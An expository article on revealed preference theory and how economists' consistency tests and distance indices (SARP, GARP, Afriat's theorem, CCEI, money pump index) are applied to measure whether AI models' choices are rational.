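# Measuring how far an AI system's choices are from rational choice

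## What it means for choices to be rationalizable

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what an agent prefers from what it chooses. They call a set of choices rationalizable if one stable preference could have produced all of them. Paul Samuelson began the theory in 1938 with shoppers in mind. Researchers now also apply it to AI models, because people have started letting these models choose products and investments for them.

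Suppose that such a model, shown two options at a time, picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. No ranking of the three fits, since whichever option stands on top has lost one of its comparisons. For the person who delegated the decision this is a practical problem. She cannot predict from the three answers what the model will take when x, y and z are all on offer, and she has no ranking to hold against her own. She can also lose money. Let the model hold z, and let a trader offer y in exchange for z and a small fee. The model prefers y, so it pays. The trader then offers x for y and a second fee, then z for x and a third, and the model is back with z and three fees poorer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, single out this exposure as the economic cost of delegating to a model whose choices cycle. (The money pump index, one of the scores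 for priced options, puts a number on it.)

Cycles are uncommon in their data. Whenever a model preferred investment a to b and b to c, they checked whether it also preferred a to c. Four of the twelve models passed every check, and the lowest pass rate was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Each investment had only two attributes, an expected return and a standard deviation, which probably makes consistency easier than it would be for holidays or job candidates.

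### Options in a list

A menu is the set of options offered in one question. A choice function gives the option picked from each menu. Theorists often let it return several options when the agent would be content with any of them, and write c(A) for the set of options picked from menu A. An agent who picks x but not y from a menu containing both reveals a preference for x over y.

*A rational measure of irrationality* (Carpentiere, Giarlotta and Watson, 2023) uses the standard definition of rationalizability. A choice rule c is rationalizable if there is a relation "beats", which never runs both ways between two options, such that for every menu A, c(A) contains exactly the options in A that nothing else in A beats. The relation cannot contain a cycle. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, every option in the menu {x, y, z} would be beaten and the agent would have nothing to pick.

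Testing directly whether choices are rationalizable would require searching through all possible relations, but checking two conditions on the choices gives the same answer. Contraction consistency, or axiom alpha, requires that an option picked from a large menu also be picked from every smaller menu that contains it. Someone who takes the fish from the full menu should still take it after the kitchen runs out of lamb. Expansion consistency, or axiom gamma, requires that an option picked from both menu A and menu B also be picked from the two menus combined. Amartya Sen proved in 1971 that a choice rule is rationalizable if and only if it satisfies both conditions, a result that *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) states in this form.

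To prove that a rule satisfying alpha and gamma is rationalizable, we say that y beats x if x is not a pick from the pair {x, y}. If x is a pick from some menu A, then by alpha it is also a pick from every pair {x, y} with y in A, so nothing in A beats it. Conversely, if nothing in A beats x, then x is a pick from each of those pairs, and repeated use of gamma makes it a pick from their union, which is A. So the picks from A are exactly the unbeaten options. A rationalizable rule also satisfies both axioms. Alpha holds because an option that is unbeaten in a menu is unbeaten in any smaller menu that contains it, and gamma holds because an option that is unbeaten in both A and B is unbeaten in their union.

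The cyclic model fails alpha whatever it picks from the full menu. If it picks x from {x, y, z}, alpha requires it to pick x from {x, z}, but it picked z. Picking y or z fails in the same way, because each loses to another option in some pair. Gamma adds a requirement beyond alpha only when the rule may return several options. Suppose an agent accepts both options in every pair but only y from {x, y, z}. Alpha holds because the agent also accepts y in every pair that contains it. Gamma fails because the agent accepts x from {x, y} and from {x, z}, but not from {x, y, z}.

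*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* describes rationalizability as a minimal condition of rationality, and the relation behind the choices need not be a full ranking. Let x beat y and y beat z, with neither of x and z beating the other. The agent then picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, either one from {x, z}, and x from the full menu. These choices satisfy alpha and gamma, but no ranking produces them, even one with ties, because a ranking that puts x above y and y above z must put x above z. Excluding this case takes a stronger expansion condition, beta, which requires that if two menus are nested and share a pick, every pick from the smaller one is also a pick from the larger. As *The Satisfiability Problem for Boolean Set Theory with a Choice Correspondence* (2017) records, alpha and beta together amount to the weak axiom of revealed preference for choices from menus. If the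 agent gives exactly one answer per menu, rationalizable choices always come from a ranking, because every pair then has a winner, and a relation without cycles in which every pair has a winner is a ranking.

Very few of the ways an agent could choose are consistent with a ranking of the options. With three options, there are 24 choice functions on the menus of two or more options, and six of them follow a ranking. With four options, there are 20,736 choice functions, and 24 of them follow a ranking.

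Sen's theorem assumes an answer for every menu, and a list of 18 options has 262,125 menus of two or more. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a survey by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), gives a condition from Marcel Richter (1966) that applies when only some menus have answers. A revealed preference is strict when the agent picked one option and passed over the other. The data fit a complete and transitive preference, with ties allowed, exactly when no cycle of revealed preferences includes a strict one. If the agent picks only one option from each menu, every revealed preference is strict.

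### Options with prices

The older theory deals with budgets. On day t the agent faces a list of prices p_t and buys a bundle x_t, which is a list of quantities. A bundle x costs p_t · x at that day's prices. If x_s would have cost no more than x_t on day t, the agent could have bought x_s but chose x_t, which reveals a preference for x_t. If x_s would have cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because the agent could have bought x_s and used the money left over to buy more of something.

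Under Samuelson's weak axiom, an agent who buys x_t when x_s was affordable must not later buy x_s when x_t was strictly cheaper. The axiom compares only two days at a time, so it doesn't rule out cycles of contradictory choices over three or more days. In the following purchases of three goods, the agent spends 4 every day.

| Day | Prices of the three goods | Bundle bought | Cost of bundle 1 | Cost of bundle 2 | Cost of bundle 3 |
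|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | bundle 1: (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | bundle 2: (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | bundle 3: (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 5 | 4 |

On day 1 the agent takes bundle 1 although bundle 2 is cheaper. On day 2 it takes bundle 2 although bundle 3 is cheaper, and on day 3 it takes bundle 3 although bundle 1 is cheaper. Each day, the agent cannot afford the remaining bundle, so no two choices contradict each other and the weak axiom holds. But the three choices together form a cycle.

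Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap in 1950 with the Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference (SARP), which rules out cycles of any length in the preferences revealed by choices. PrefGraph's *Axiomatic Consistency Tests*, the documentation of a software package, represents each purchase as a dot and each revealed preference as an arrow, so that testing an axiom means looking for loops. The strong and weak axioms differ only when there are three or more goods. With two goods, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, any data that contain a longer cycle also contain a contradiction between the choices on two days, so a two-good experiment can test only the weak axiom.

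Suppose an agent faces the same prices and budget twice, spends the whole budget both times, and buys different bundles. Each bundle was affordable when the agent bought the other, so the two choices form a cycle and violate SARP. But the agent may be indifferent between the bundles. The Generalized Axiom, GARP, allows for this by forbidding only cycles with at least one strict link. This matters for AI models because their answers often vary from one run to the next, and two different answers to the same budget question cannot violate GARP on their own if both spend the whole budget.

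The argument for strict preference assumes that leftover money is useful, which is easy to overlook in a prompt about groceries. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of a consumer who buys one unit of good 1 at prices 3 and 2, and later one unit of good 2 at prices 2 and 3. This violates GARP, but if goods come only in whole units, the consumer could afford just one item each time and may have liked both equally. The violation does count as evidence of irrationality if the consumer could have spent the leftover money on some divisible good, observed or not.

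### Afriat's theorem

A utility-maximizer who wants more of every good satisfies GARP, since otherwise a bundle would have to be better than itself. The surprising part is the converse, which goes back to Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1967. In the form that Dziewulski and colleagues give, the theorem makes three statements about a finite set of purchases equivalent. The first is that the data satisfy GARP. The second is that there are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t, one pair for each observation, such that for all s and t

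u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t).

The third is that some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the data. Without the requirement that the function be strictly increasing, every dataset would pass, because an agent indifferent between all bundles could have bought anything.

One can read u_t as the utility of the bundle bought on day t, and λ_t as the value of a little extra money on that day. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) credits this interpretation to Hal Varian. The inequality then means that x_s can be better than x_t by at most its extra cost on day t, converted into utility. If x_s was cheaper than x_t that day, the right-hand side is negative, so x_s has to be worse.

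The absence of cycles guarantees a utility function because it lets us sort the purchases into layers. The top layer holds the purchases to which the data reveal nothing strictly superior, directly or through a chain. The next layer holds those inferior only to purchases in the top layer, and so on down. Every purchase in a layer gets the same number u, and u never rises from one layer to the next. If a bundle from a higher layer had been affordable when the agent bought one from a lower layer, the two would have been sorted differently. The higher bundle therefore cost more than the one the agent bought, and a large enough λ for the lower purchase makes the inequality hold. The proof by Dziewulski and colleagues uses GARP only once, to rule out that one of two purchases in the same layer was strictly cheaper when the agent bought the other.

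The numbers u_t and λ_t define a utility function in which the utility of any bundle x is the smallest value of u_t + λ_t p_t · (x − x_t) across all days t. If a bundle was affordable on day t, that day's formula gives it at most u_t, so its utility cannot exceed u_t. The bundle bought on day t has utility exactly u_t, because the inequalities ensure that every other day's formula gives it at least u_t.

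For days 1 and 2 of the table, setting u_1 = 0, u_2 = −1 and both λ equal to 1 satisfies the inequalities. The utility of quantities a, b and c of the three goods is then the smaller of a + 2b + 3c − 4 and 3a + b + 2c − 5. Bundle 1 has utility 0 and bundle 2 has utility −1, and nothing affordable on either day has higher utility than what the agent bought that day. Once day 3 is added, no numbers satisfy all the inequalities. The three around the cycle are u_2 − u_1 ≤ −λ_1, u_3 − u_2 ≤ −λ_2 and u_1 − u_3 ≤ −λ_3. They can't all hold, because their left sides add up to zero and their right sides to a negative number. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) uses the same summation to show in general that data with Afriat numbers satisfy GARP.

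The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that, because the condition is both necessary and sufficient, an AI model that satisfies it cannot fail any other test of utility maximization on the same data. The evaluator does not need to know which answers were right. The theorem does not determine which utility function the model follows, since many will fit, and a model can follow a terrible one with perfect consistency.

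### From prompt to data

To study an AI model's choices, researchers have to present each menu as text and read the choice from the model's reply. Buchanan and Foster tell the model that it has two options for its annual financial portfolio, describe options A and B in a sentence each, ask for the letter only, and end the prompt with "I choose Option". They treat whatever the model writes next as its choice. For budget data, Andrews suggests giving the model a role, a list of prices and an income, asking it to divide the money, and then varying the prices and income. Andrews would test consistency only within one role, since a model told to be a retired teacher may have different preferences from the same model told to be a student.

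Each question normally goes into a fresh session. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), which asks for probabilities instead of purchases, does this to imitate real use, where questions come from different people with no shared context. Fresh sessions also prevent the model from looking up its earlier answers and staying consistent with them, which a human subject in a laboratory can do from memory.

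Some replies are not choices. In the Buchanan and Foster experiment, Llama 3.1 70B put roughly a quarter of its probability on words other than the permitted letters. Researchers can forbid such replies in the prompt, discard them, or treat "none of these" as an answer. Carpentiere and colleagues take the last approach in their theory, which lets the agent pick nothing from a menu.

The largest exercise of this kind so far is probably in Chang, Saito and Zhu's *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026). The options are 18 Apple Watches that differ in features such as case size, colour and price. The menus are all the pairs, all the triples and 3 percent of the menus of each larger size, 8,807 in total. The prompt tells the model to act as a buyer spending its own money and to answer with the number of one watch, without ties or refusals.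 They gave each model every menu 2,000 times with the watches in random order, for about 17.6 million answers per model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports a similar but smaller experiment, with 1,000 shopping runs per product category and the products reshuffled across runs.

The type of data depends on how many times the agent is asked to choose from each menu. Asking once per menu gives a choice function, which either follows a ranking or does not. Analysts should be wary of allowing ties in that ranking, because a single answer shows that one option was acceptable but not whether others were too. An agent indifferent between all the options could therefore have given any set of single answers. For listed options, the sensible benchmark is then a strict ranking, and the test is SARP.

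Asking a model each question many times shows how often it picks each option. If it picks x from {x, y} in 1,460 of 2,000 runs, a single run would have had about a one in four chance of recording y, so the ranking inferred from it would have depended on luck. Buchanan and Foster count x as preferred to y if the model picks x more often, which treats 51 percent the same as 99 percent. Chang and colleagues keep the frequencies and compare them with a random utility model, in which each answer follows a ranking drawn at random from a probability distribution over rankings.

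### Three decisions behind a distance score

All the axioms so far are yes-or-no tests. A distance score measures how much the choices would have to change to pass, and Carpentiere and colleagues break its construction into three steps. The first is to fix a benchmark, the set of behaviours that count as rational and score zero. The second is to choose a measure of how much one behaviour differs from another. The third is to find the behaviour in the benchmark that is nearest to the observed one. The distance between the two is the score.

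Suppose the cyclic model picks x from the full menu. Let the benchmark be the six strict rankings, and let the measure be the smallest number of menus on which the model's answer would have to change to match one of them. The ranking x, y, z differs from the model's choices only on the menu {x, z}. The other five rankings differ on two or three menus, so the score is 1.

Each of the first two decisions can change this result. If users ask about {x, z} ten times as often as about anything else, it makes sense to count an error there ten times. The ranking x, y, z then has a weighted error of 10, while y, z, x and z, x, y have 2 each, so the nearest rational agent no longer ranks x first. Alternatively, one can weight the menus equally and count how many options must be added to or removed from the picks. Replacing z with x in the menu {x, z} takes two changes. If the benchmark also admits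 preferences that have no cycles but are not full rankings, adding x alongside z is enough, and the score falls from 2 to 1.

The same method works outside preferences. Andrews and Sarkar compare a model's stated probabilities with the set of coherent probability forecasts, and measure distance by the largest change to any single probability. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two events that exclude each other, and 0.8167 for the event that one of them happens. The first two numbers should add up to the third, but they fall short by 0.0334. Spreading the correction evenly over the three numbers moves each by about 0.0111, which is also the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee against the model. The distance equals this profit because of the measure Andrews and Sarkar chose, and other measures of change do not generally give the same result.

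The third decision, the minimization, limits what anyone can measure. Three options have six rankings, which can be checked by hand, but the 18 watches have about 6.4 quadrillion. Chang and colleagues note that for tables of frequencies, even deciding whether the distance is zero is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every case as the list of options grows.

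## Pass-or-fail tests of AI models and what they cannot tell apart

Testing an axiom on single answers is far easier than minimizing a distance, because looking for a cycle takes almost no time. In *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, a benchmark included with the PrefGraph software package, the analysis takes 3.3 milliseconds per case, much less than the model takes to answer. Andrews observes that most research on the rationality of language models documents whether particular properties are present.

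### Cycles in pairs, reversals in larger menus

Language models seldom contradict themselves when they compare options two at a time. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports on three models' comparisons of pairs of answers to the same question. GPT-4o produced a cycle in 4.7 percent of testable triples, Llama-4 in 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3 percent. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) applies experiments designed for human subjects to ten versions of Llama 2 and 3. These models generally satisfied transitivity, and only the chat and instruction-following versions violated it.

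Models choose less consistently from larger menus. *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested four small open models on recommending films, in scenarios built from the viewer ratings in MovieLens-100K. The models violated transitivity in 5 to 13 percent of tests, but axiom alpha in 37 to 65 percent and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which forbids an added option from reversing the choice between two others, in 30 to 59 percent. Similarly, the models in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment rejected investments that were worse in every respect but violated independence of irrelevant alternatives across prompts, according to the abstract quoted on the blog Economist Writing Every Day.

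The PrefGraph benchmark shows how such a reversal happens. It tested GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the results illustrate the method but are weak evidence about current systems. The model had five workplace tasks: routing support tickets, handling system alerts, moderating content, screening job applicants and approving purchases. Each task had five possible actions, ten written cases and five alternative prompts. For every case and prompt, the model chose from 15 menus, made up of all ten pairs of actions and five triples.

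One applicant had five years of Python experience but no computer science degree and no work on distributed systems. The model chose "phone screen" when the only other option was "hold", but it chose "hold" when "auto-reject" was added. Rejection was the harshest option, so adding it made "hold" the middle one. Economists call this shift toward the middle option the compromise effect.

At temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, the model passed SARP in 92 percent of cases for alerts, 88 percent for support, 84 percent for procurement, 82 percent for content moderation and 74 percent for job screening. Some of the failures may not be faults. In a few severe moderation cases, the model refused every mild action. This violates SARP, but PrefGraph suggests reading it as a hard safety constraint, which a developer might well want.

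Other failures can cost the user money. Andrews cites a 2025 conference paper in which Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper used models' incoherent probabilities to construct bets that were certain to take money from the models. They also used intransitive preferences to construct sequences of trades that did the same. They proposed correcting the models' outputs afterwards to remove the vulnerability.

### Models that reason before answering

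*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested several families of open models on the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. An agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy these axioms behaves as if it maximized expected utility.

- For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options in opposite orders. The model complied if it chose the same option both times.
- For transitivity, they asked about all three pairs from a set of three options. In one set the model had to compare a lie that saves a life, a truth that costs a life, and a silence that costs a life.
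- For continuity, the model chose between a certain $20 and a lottery over $30 and $10. The chance of the $30 rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five points, and the model should have switched to the lottery once and stayed there.
- For independence, they first compared $30 with $20. They then turned each prize into a 67 percent chance of winning it and a 33 percent chance of $10, which should not have changed the preference.

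Tak and colleagues found that models across families and sizes complied with the axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. They conclude that models without reasoning are too inconsistent for use in economic or game-theoretic settings. Part of the improvement may come from better arithmetic, because the prompts for continuity and independence tell the model to maximize its monetary gain, so it can calculate the right answer. A model can therefore do well on these questions without having stable preferences in cases where no formula gives the answer.

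A more recent test than PrefGraph's gave similar results. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. They took 100 statements about outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then asked each model to choose between every version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, repeating each comparison 20 times. A model passed the test for an unrelated outcome if it chose each better version at least as often as the worse ones.

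Pass rates ranged from 10.1 percent, for a model with only pre-training, to 80.1 percent, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they identified the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average.

Reasoning raised the pass rate of the full-size GPT-5.4 from 41.3 to 58.6 percent, and its smallest variant's from 25.3 to 58.2 percent. But it lowered the rate of GLM-4.5, a Chinese open model, from 79.5 to 70.7 percent. The gains also varied widely by subject. GPT-5.4 rose from 56 to 90 percent on statements about life and species, but only from 7 to 10 percent on religion. If reasoning gave models stable preferences in general, we would expect more improvement where they started worst.

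### Longer tests fail more agents

Suppose an agent follows a ranking but accidentally picks another option on 2 percent of menus. Its chance of making no slips on PrefGraph's 15 menus is 0.98^15, or about 74 percent, so it passes SARP at least that often. If it slips on 5 percent of menus, it passes at least about 46 percent of the time.

The actual chance of passing is a little higher, because the test cannot detect some mistakes. For example, an agent might pick its worst option over its second worst when offered only those two. None of its other choices contradict this one, since every larger menu contains an option it prefers to both. Its choices still fit a ranking, but one that reverses the agent's true order for those two options.

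GPT-4o-mini's 74 percent in job screening is therefore roughly what an otherwise perfect agent would score if it erred on one menu in 50. Its 92 percent on alerts corresponds to an error on about one menu in 180. Both error rates are small, even though the pass rates differ by 18 points. Occasional errors are also only one possible explanation. PrefGraph attributes most of the reversals in job screening to the compromise effect, a systematic habit that would probably recur on similar cases. A user can't tell from the pass rate alone whether the model makes occasional errors or has a systematic habit.

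Differences between prompts in the benchmark deserve even less weight, because each combination of task and prompt has only ten cases. With so few cases, a prompt with a true pass rate of 85 percent would get seven or fewer passes about 18 percent of the time.

It is easy to ask a language model many questions, so tests can become very long. Chang and colleagues used 8,807 menus in their experiment with watches. An agent that made an error on one menu in a thousand would answer all of them without error about once in 6,700 attempts. Andrews suggests having a second model propose new choice problems based on earlier results, which is a good way to find violations. But if the search continues until it finds one, nearly every imperfect agent will fail, and the result will depend on how long the evaluator searched. Tests of probability forecasts have a similar problem. Andrews and Sarkar found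 more incoherence when the events had richer logical relationships, but such events also give forecasts more constraints to violate.

Asking the same question repeatedly also makes an exact test harder to pass. PrefGraph gave GPT-4o-mini each menu 20 times at temperature 0.7, where answers can vary, and tested whether the choice frequencies fitted a random utility model. Pass rates ranged from 30 to 90 percent across tasks and prompts, mostly 20 to 30 points below the SARP rates. In the clear-cut moderation cases, the rate fell from 60 to 13 percent.

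This is odd at first sight, because random utility is the looser standard. An agent that always follows one ranking satisfies it automatically. But the test now covers 300 answers per case instead of 15, and one stray answer can be enough to fail it. Say the model picks x from {x, y} in 19 of 20 runs, and from {x, y, z} in all 20. In a random utility model, adding an option can never make x more likely, so these frequencies fail if one takes them at face value, even though a rerun might well reverse them. (Frequencies from finite samples can violate an exact condition when the underlying probabilities satisfy it.)

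PrefGraph concludes that the inconsistency is "structural, not noise", because only 8 to 12 percent of menus produced mixed answers. But that is one or two of the 15 menus in an average case, and those mixed answers could account for many of the failures.

A test that allows for sampling error gives better evidence of structure. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to compare 50 items in pairs on each of four tasks. They tested whether one fixed score per item plus independent noise could explain the answers. They call this a random utility model, but it is the narrower single-utility noise model. Under this noise model, an agent that usually picks i over j and j over k must pick i over k at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices.

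One task was a driverless-car dilemma in which the model had to choose whom to sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues rejected the explanation that a single utility function produced the choices for nearly all combinations of model and task, and the violations remained significant when they held the prompt and the order of the options fixed. A plain transitivity test would also have failed GPT-OSS, but it would have failed a model whose choices were intransitive only because of a chance error too.

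### Random choosers that pass

Short tests are easy to pass by chance. If an agent compares x, y and z in pairs, there are eight possible sets of answers, and only two are cycles. An agent that flips a coin for each answer therefore passes 75 percent of the time.

In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed using random choosers to measure the power of revealed preference tests. For budget data, the analyst simulates many consumers who pick bundles at random from the same budgets the real subjects faced. The share of simulated consumers who violate the axiom is the power of the test. If most simulated consumers pass, a real subject's pass is weak evidence of rational choice. For menus with few options, we can calculate the share exactly instead of simulating it.

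| Menus in the test | Possible sets of answers | Sets that follow a ranking | Chance that a random chooser passes | Chance of no slip at 2 percent per menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairs from three options | 8 | 6 | 75% | 94% |
| The same pairs and the triple | 24 | 6 | 25% | 92% |
| Ten pairs from five options | 1,024 | 120 | 12% | 82% |
| The same pairs and five triples | 248,832 | 120 | 0.05% | 74% |

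The last row is PrefGraph's design. Five options have 120 rankings, and each ranking produces exactly one set of answers, so a random chooser passes about once in 2,074 attempts. The extra menus make a pass good evidence that the model wasn't answering at random, but they also cause more agents with only occasional slips to fail.

A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce cycles in only 25 percent of triples, so Gemini-2.5's violation rate of 15.3 percent is closer to random choice than it may appear. The random judge's rate in *LFQA-HP-1M* would be higher than 25 percent, because the analysis leaves out some triples as untestable, and none of those can be cycles.

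The same correction narrows the gap that Upadhyay found between pairs and larger menus. If a random chooser picks x from {x, y, z}, alpha requires it to pick x from both {x, y} and {x, z}. It does so a quarter of the time, so it violates alpha in 75 percent of such tests, compared with 25 percent for transitivity. If the film menus were triples, the recommenders violated transitivity at between a fifth and a half of its random rate and alpha at between a half and nearly nine-tenths of its random rate, so they still did worse on alpha.

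The recommenders violated axiom beta in only 4 to 6 percent of tests, a result to interpret with even more caution. Beta can't fail when the agent gives one answer per menu, because if two nested menus share a pick, it is the only pick from both. A low violation rate could therefore mean that the models had few opportunities to fail.

Ajayi and colleagues' test has a similar limitation. A model passes if its choices never move in the wrong direction, so a model whose choices never move at all also passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, and its average curves were notably flat. Only 58 percent of its individual curves with reasoning showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any model, compared with 87.4 percent for the pre-trained model that ranked last. Flat curves are not necessarily a defect. A model that would choose a cure for a disease over any sum of money is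 coherent, but we learn little about how consistently it values money by varying the sum.

Bronars's calculation measures power only against an agent that chooses at random, and faulty models may behave differently. For example, a model might always pick the first option in the list. If the options keep the same order on every menu, that order serves as a ranking, and the model passes SARP however many menus it sees. The completeness test by Tak and colleagues would catch this model because it swaps the order of the options.

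### The case for exact tests

Binary tests have the advantage that the evaluator doesn't have to choose a measure of distance. In the cyclic example with three options, the weights on the menus and the method of counting changes affected the score and the nearest ranking, but no ranking fitted the answers under any of these choices. Two evaluators who use the same benchmark and data can therefore agree on which models pass even if they disagree about every weight.

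If a model passes an exact test, there is also nothing further to check in the same data, as with GARP and Afriat's theorem. Andrews contrasts this with the usual tests of selected properties. A model that passes all of those might still fail a test of another property.

The guarantee covers only the questions the model answered. A model can pass the test on every pair of options and then reverse a choice when a third option is added, as GPT-4o-mini did with the job applicant. Similarly, Andrews notes that the tests in Chen and colleagues' budget experiments had enough power for their purposes but used only two goods and relatively few budgets.

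A yes-or-no answer is enough for some purposes. A trader needs only one preference cycle to exploit a model, so someone about to give that model a bank account may reasonably insist that it have no cycles. But knowing that a model failed doesn't help much in judging how far its choices are from rational. On PrefGraph's 15 menus, a random chooser is only about twice as likely to fail as an agent that follows its ranking 95 percent of the time.

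Evaluators can recover some of this information by running the test on many cases and reporting the pass rate, since agents that slip more often generally pass less often. But these rates are comparable only between tests of the same design. If we gave the agent that slips on 2 percent of menus all 26 menus that five options allow, instead of PrefGraph's 15, its chance of finishing without a slip would drop from 74 to 59 percent, even though its behaviour had not changed.

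## Measuring distance when options have prices

When options have prices, the size of a contradiction between two choices can be measured in money. Suppose an agent has 10 to spend on two goods each day. On day 1 the goods cost 1 and 2, and it buys the bundle (2, 4). On day 2 they cost 2 and 1, and it buys (4, 2). On each day the other bundle cost 8, which is 2 less than the agent spent, so the choices violate GARP.

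Economists have several indices for such data. Nearly all use GARP as the benchmark, and they differ in what must change for the data to satisfy it.

### Shrinking the budgets

The most popular index is the CCEI, which Afriat introduced in 1973. Ordinarily, a purchase reveals a preference over every bundle that cost no more that day. To compute the CCEI, the analyst picks a number e between 0 and 1 and counts only bundles that cost no more than e times what the agent spent. At e = 0.9, a bundle counts only if it cost at least 10 percent less than the agent spent. Lowering e can remove revealed preferences but never adds any, so the data satisfy GARP once e is low enough. The CCEI is the highest e at which they do.

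In the example, each rejected bundle cost 80 percent of the budget. Above 0.8, both revealed preferences hold and contradict each other. Below 0.8, neither holds, so the CCEI is 0.8.

Binary search finds this value quickly. The data pass GARP at 0.5 and 0.75, then fail at 0.875 and 0.8125, so the CCEI lies between 0.75 and 0.8125. Each further test halves the interval. The analyst can also find the exact value, because the revealed preferences change only when e passes the relative cost of some rejected bundle. Twenty-five purchases give at most 600 such ratios, and ten tests are enough to find the right one. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, give an exact algorithm whose running time grows somewhat faster than the square of the number of purchases.

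Because the CCEI applies one factor to every budget, a single bad purchase can determine the score. Hal Varian's index gives each purchase its own factor and keeps the factors as close to 1 as possible, for example by minimizing the sum of their shortfalls from 1. In the example, it is enough to cut only one of the two budgets by just over 20 percent. Varian's index is much harder to compute because the analyst can break a cycle at any of its links, and each choice affects which other cycles remain. Cherchye and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, and remains so if the analyst sums the squares or any other fixed power of the shortfalls.

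### Dropping purchases or single preferences

The Houtman-Maks index is the smallest number of purchases to drop so that the rest satisfy GARP. In the example it is 1, since either purchase satisfies GARP on its own. The index is easy to explain, and a few wild choices change it only slightly, but it is the hardest of all to compute in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a consistent set of purchases within a constant factor of the largest one. Practical cases are easier. *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* (Dean and Martin, 2011) translated the problem into one for which good solvers exist, and could then handle data sets about ten times as large as economists' earlier methods allowed.

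Counting purchases ignores how serious the contradictions are. Dean and Martin describe two consumers who each make two contradictory purchases out of an income of 10. One passed up savings of 2 and 3, and the other passed up savings of 2 and 1, yet both have the same Houtman-Maks index. Dean and Martin's own measure, now called the minimum-cost index, removes individual revealed preferences instead of whole purchases. The cost of removing a preference is the amount the agent would have saved by buying the rejected bundle. The index is the lowest total cost of removing every cycle, divided by total spending. In our example, the analyst has to remove one preference, which costs 2, and total spending is 20, so the index is 0.10. Computing this index is also NP-hard, but the same solvers work on it.

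Dean and Martin applied the index to two years of grocery purchases by 977 households. On average, they had to remove preferences worth only 0.16 percent of a household's spending. Simulated households that chose at random from the same budgets also came close to a perfect score, averaging 0.45 percent, because the budgets gave them little opportunity for expensive contradictions.

### Pricing the cycles

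The money pump index is the share of spending that a trader could extract from the agent. On day 1 the trader sells the agent (2, 4) for 10 and buys (4, 2) on the market for 8. On day 2 she sells the agent (4, 2) for 10 and buys (2, 4) for 8. Her stock is the same as before, and she is 4 richer. The agent spent 20, so the index is 0.20. For a cycle of purchases k_1, k_2, …, k_m that returns to k_1, the formula is

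MPI = Σ p_{k_i} · (x_{k_i} − x_{k_{i+1}}) / Σ p_{k_i} · x_{k_i}.

Now suppose the agent buys (4.9, 0.2) on day 2, which also costs 10. This bundle would have cost only 5.3 on day 1, so the trader gains 4.7 that day instead of 2, and the money pump index rises to 6.7/20, or 0.335. The CCEI stays at 0.8 because it depends only on the weakest preference in the cycle. The first bundle still costs 8 on day 2, so setting e just below 0.8 removes the preference for the second bundle over the first, which breaks the cycle.

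Larger data sets contain many cycles. Echenique, Lee and Shum, who proposed the index in 2011, recommended taking its mean or median over all cycles that violate GARP. But 25 purchases can form more than a trillion cycles of length ten alone. Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013 that computing the exact mean or median is NP-hard, although the largest and smallest values are quick to find.

Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimates the mean by sampling. The method puts the purchases in a random order and takes a manageable set of cycles from it. Each pair of purchases forms a cycle, and so does each run of three or more neighbours, with the last purchase linked back to the first. With 25 purchases this gives 576 cycles, and the analyst keeps those that violate GARP. Pairs appear in every ordering, but a particular longer cycle appears only when its members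 are neighbours in the right sequence, so Kader weights each cycle by the inverse of its known frequency. As the number of random orderings grows, the weighted average converges to the exact mean.

Kader tested the estimator on 396 households whose grocery purchases violated GARP. The average index was 0.0607, compared with 0.0610 when researchers count only cycles of up to four purchases, and the computation took seconds. The problem is still NP-hard in general. If an agent's only violations were in very long cycles, a random ordering would rarely contain one, so the estimate would need an impractical number of draws.

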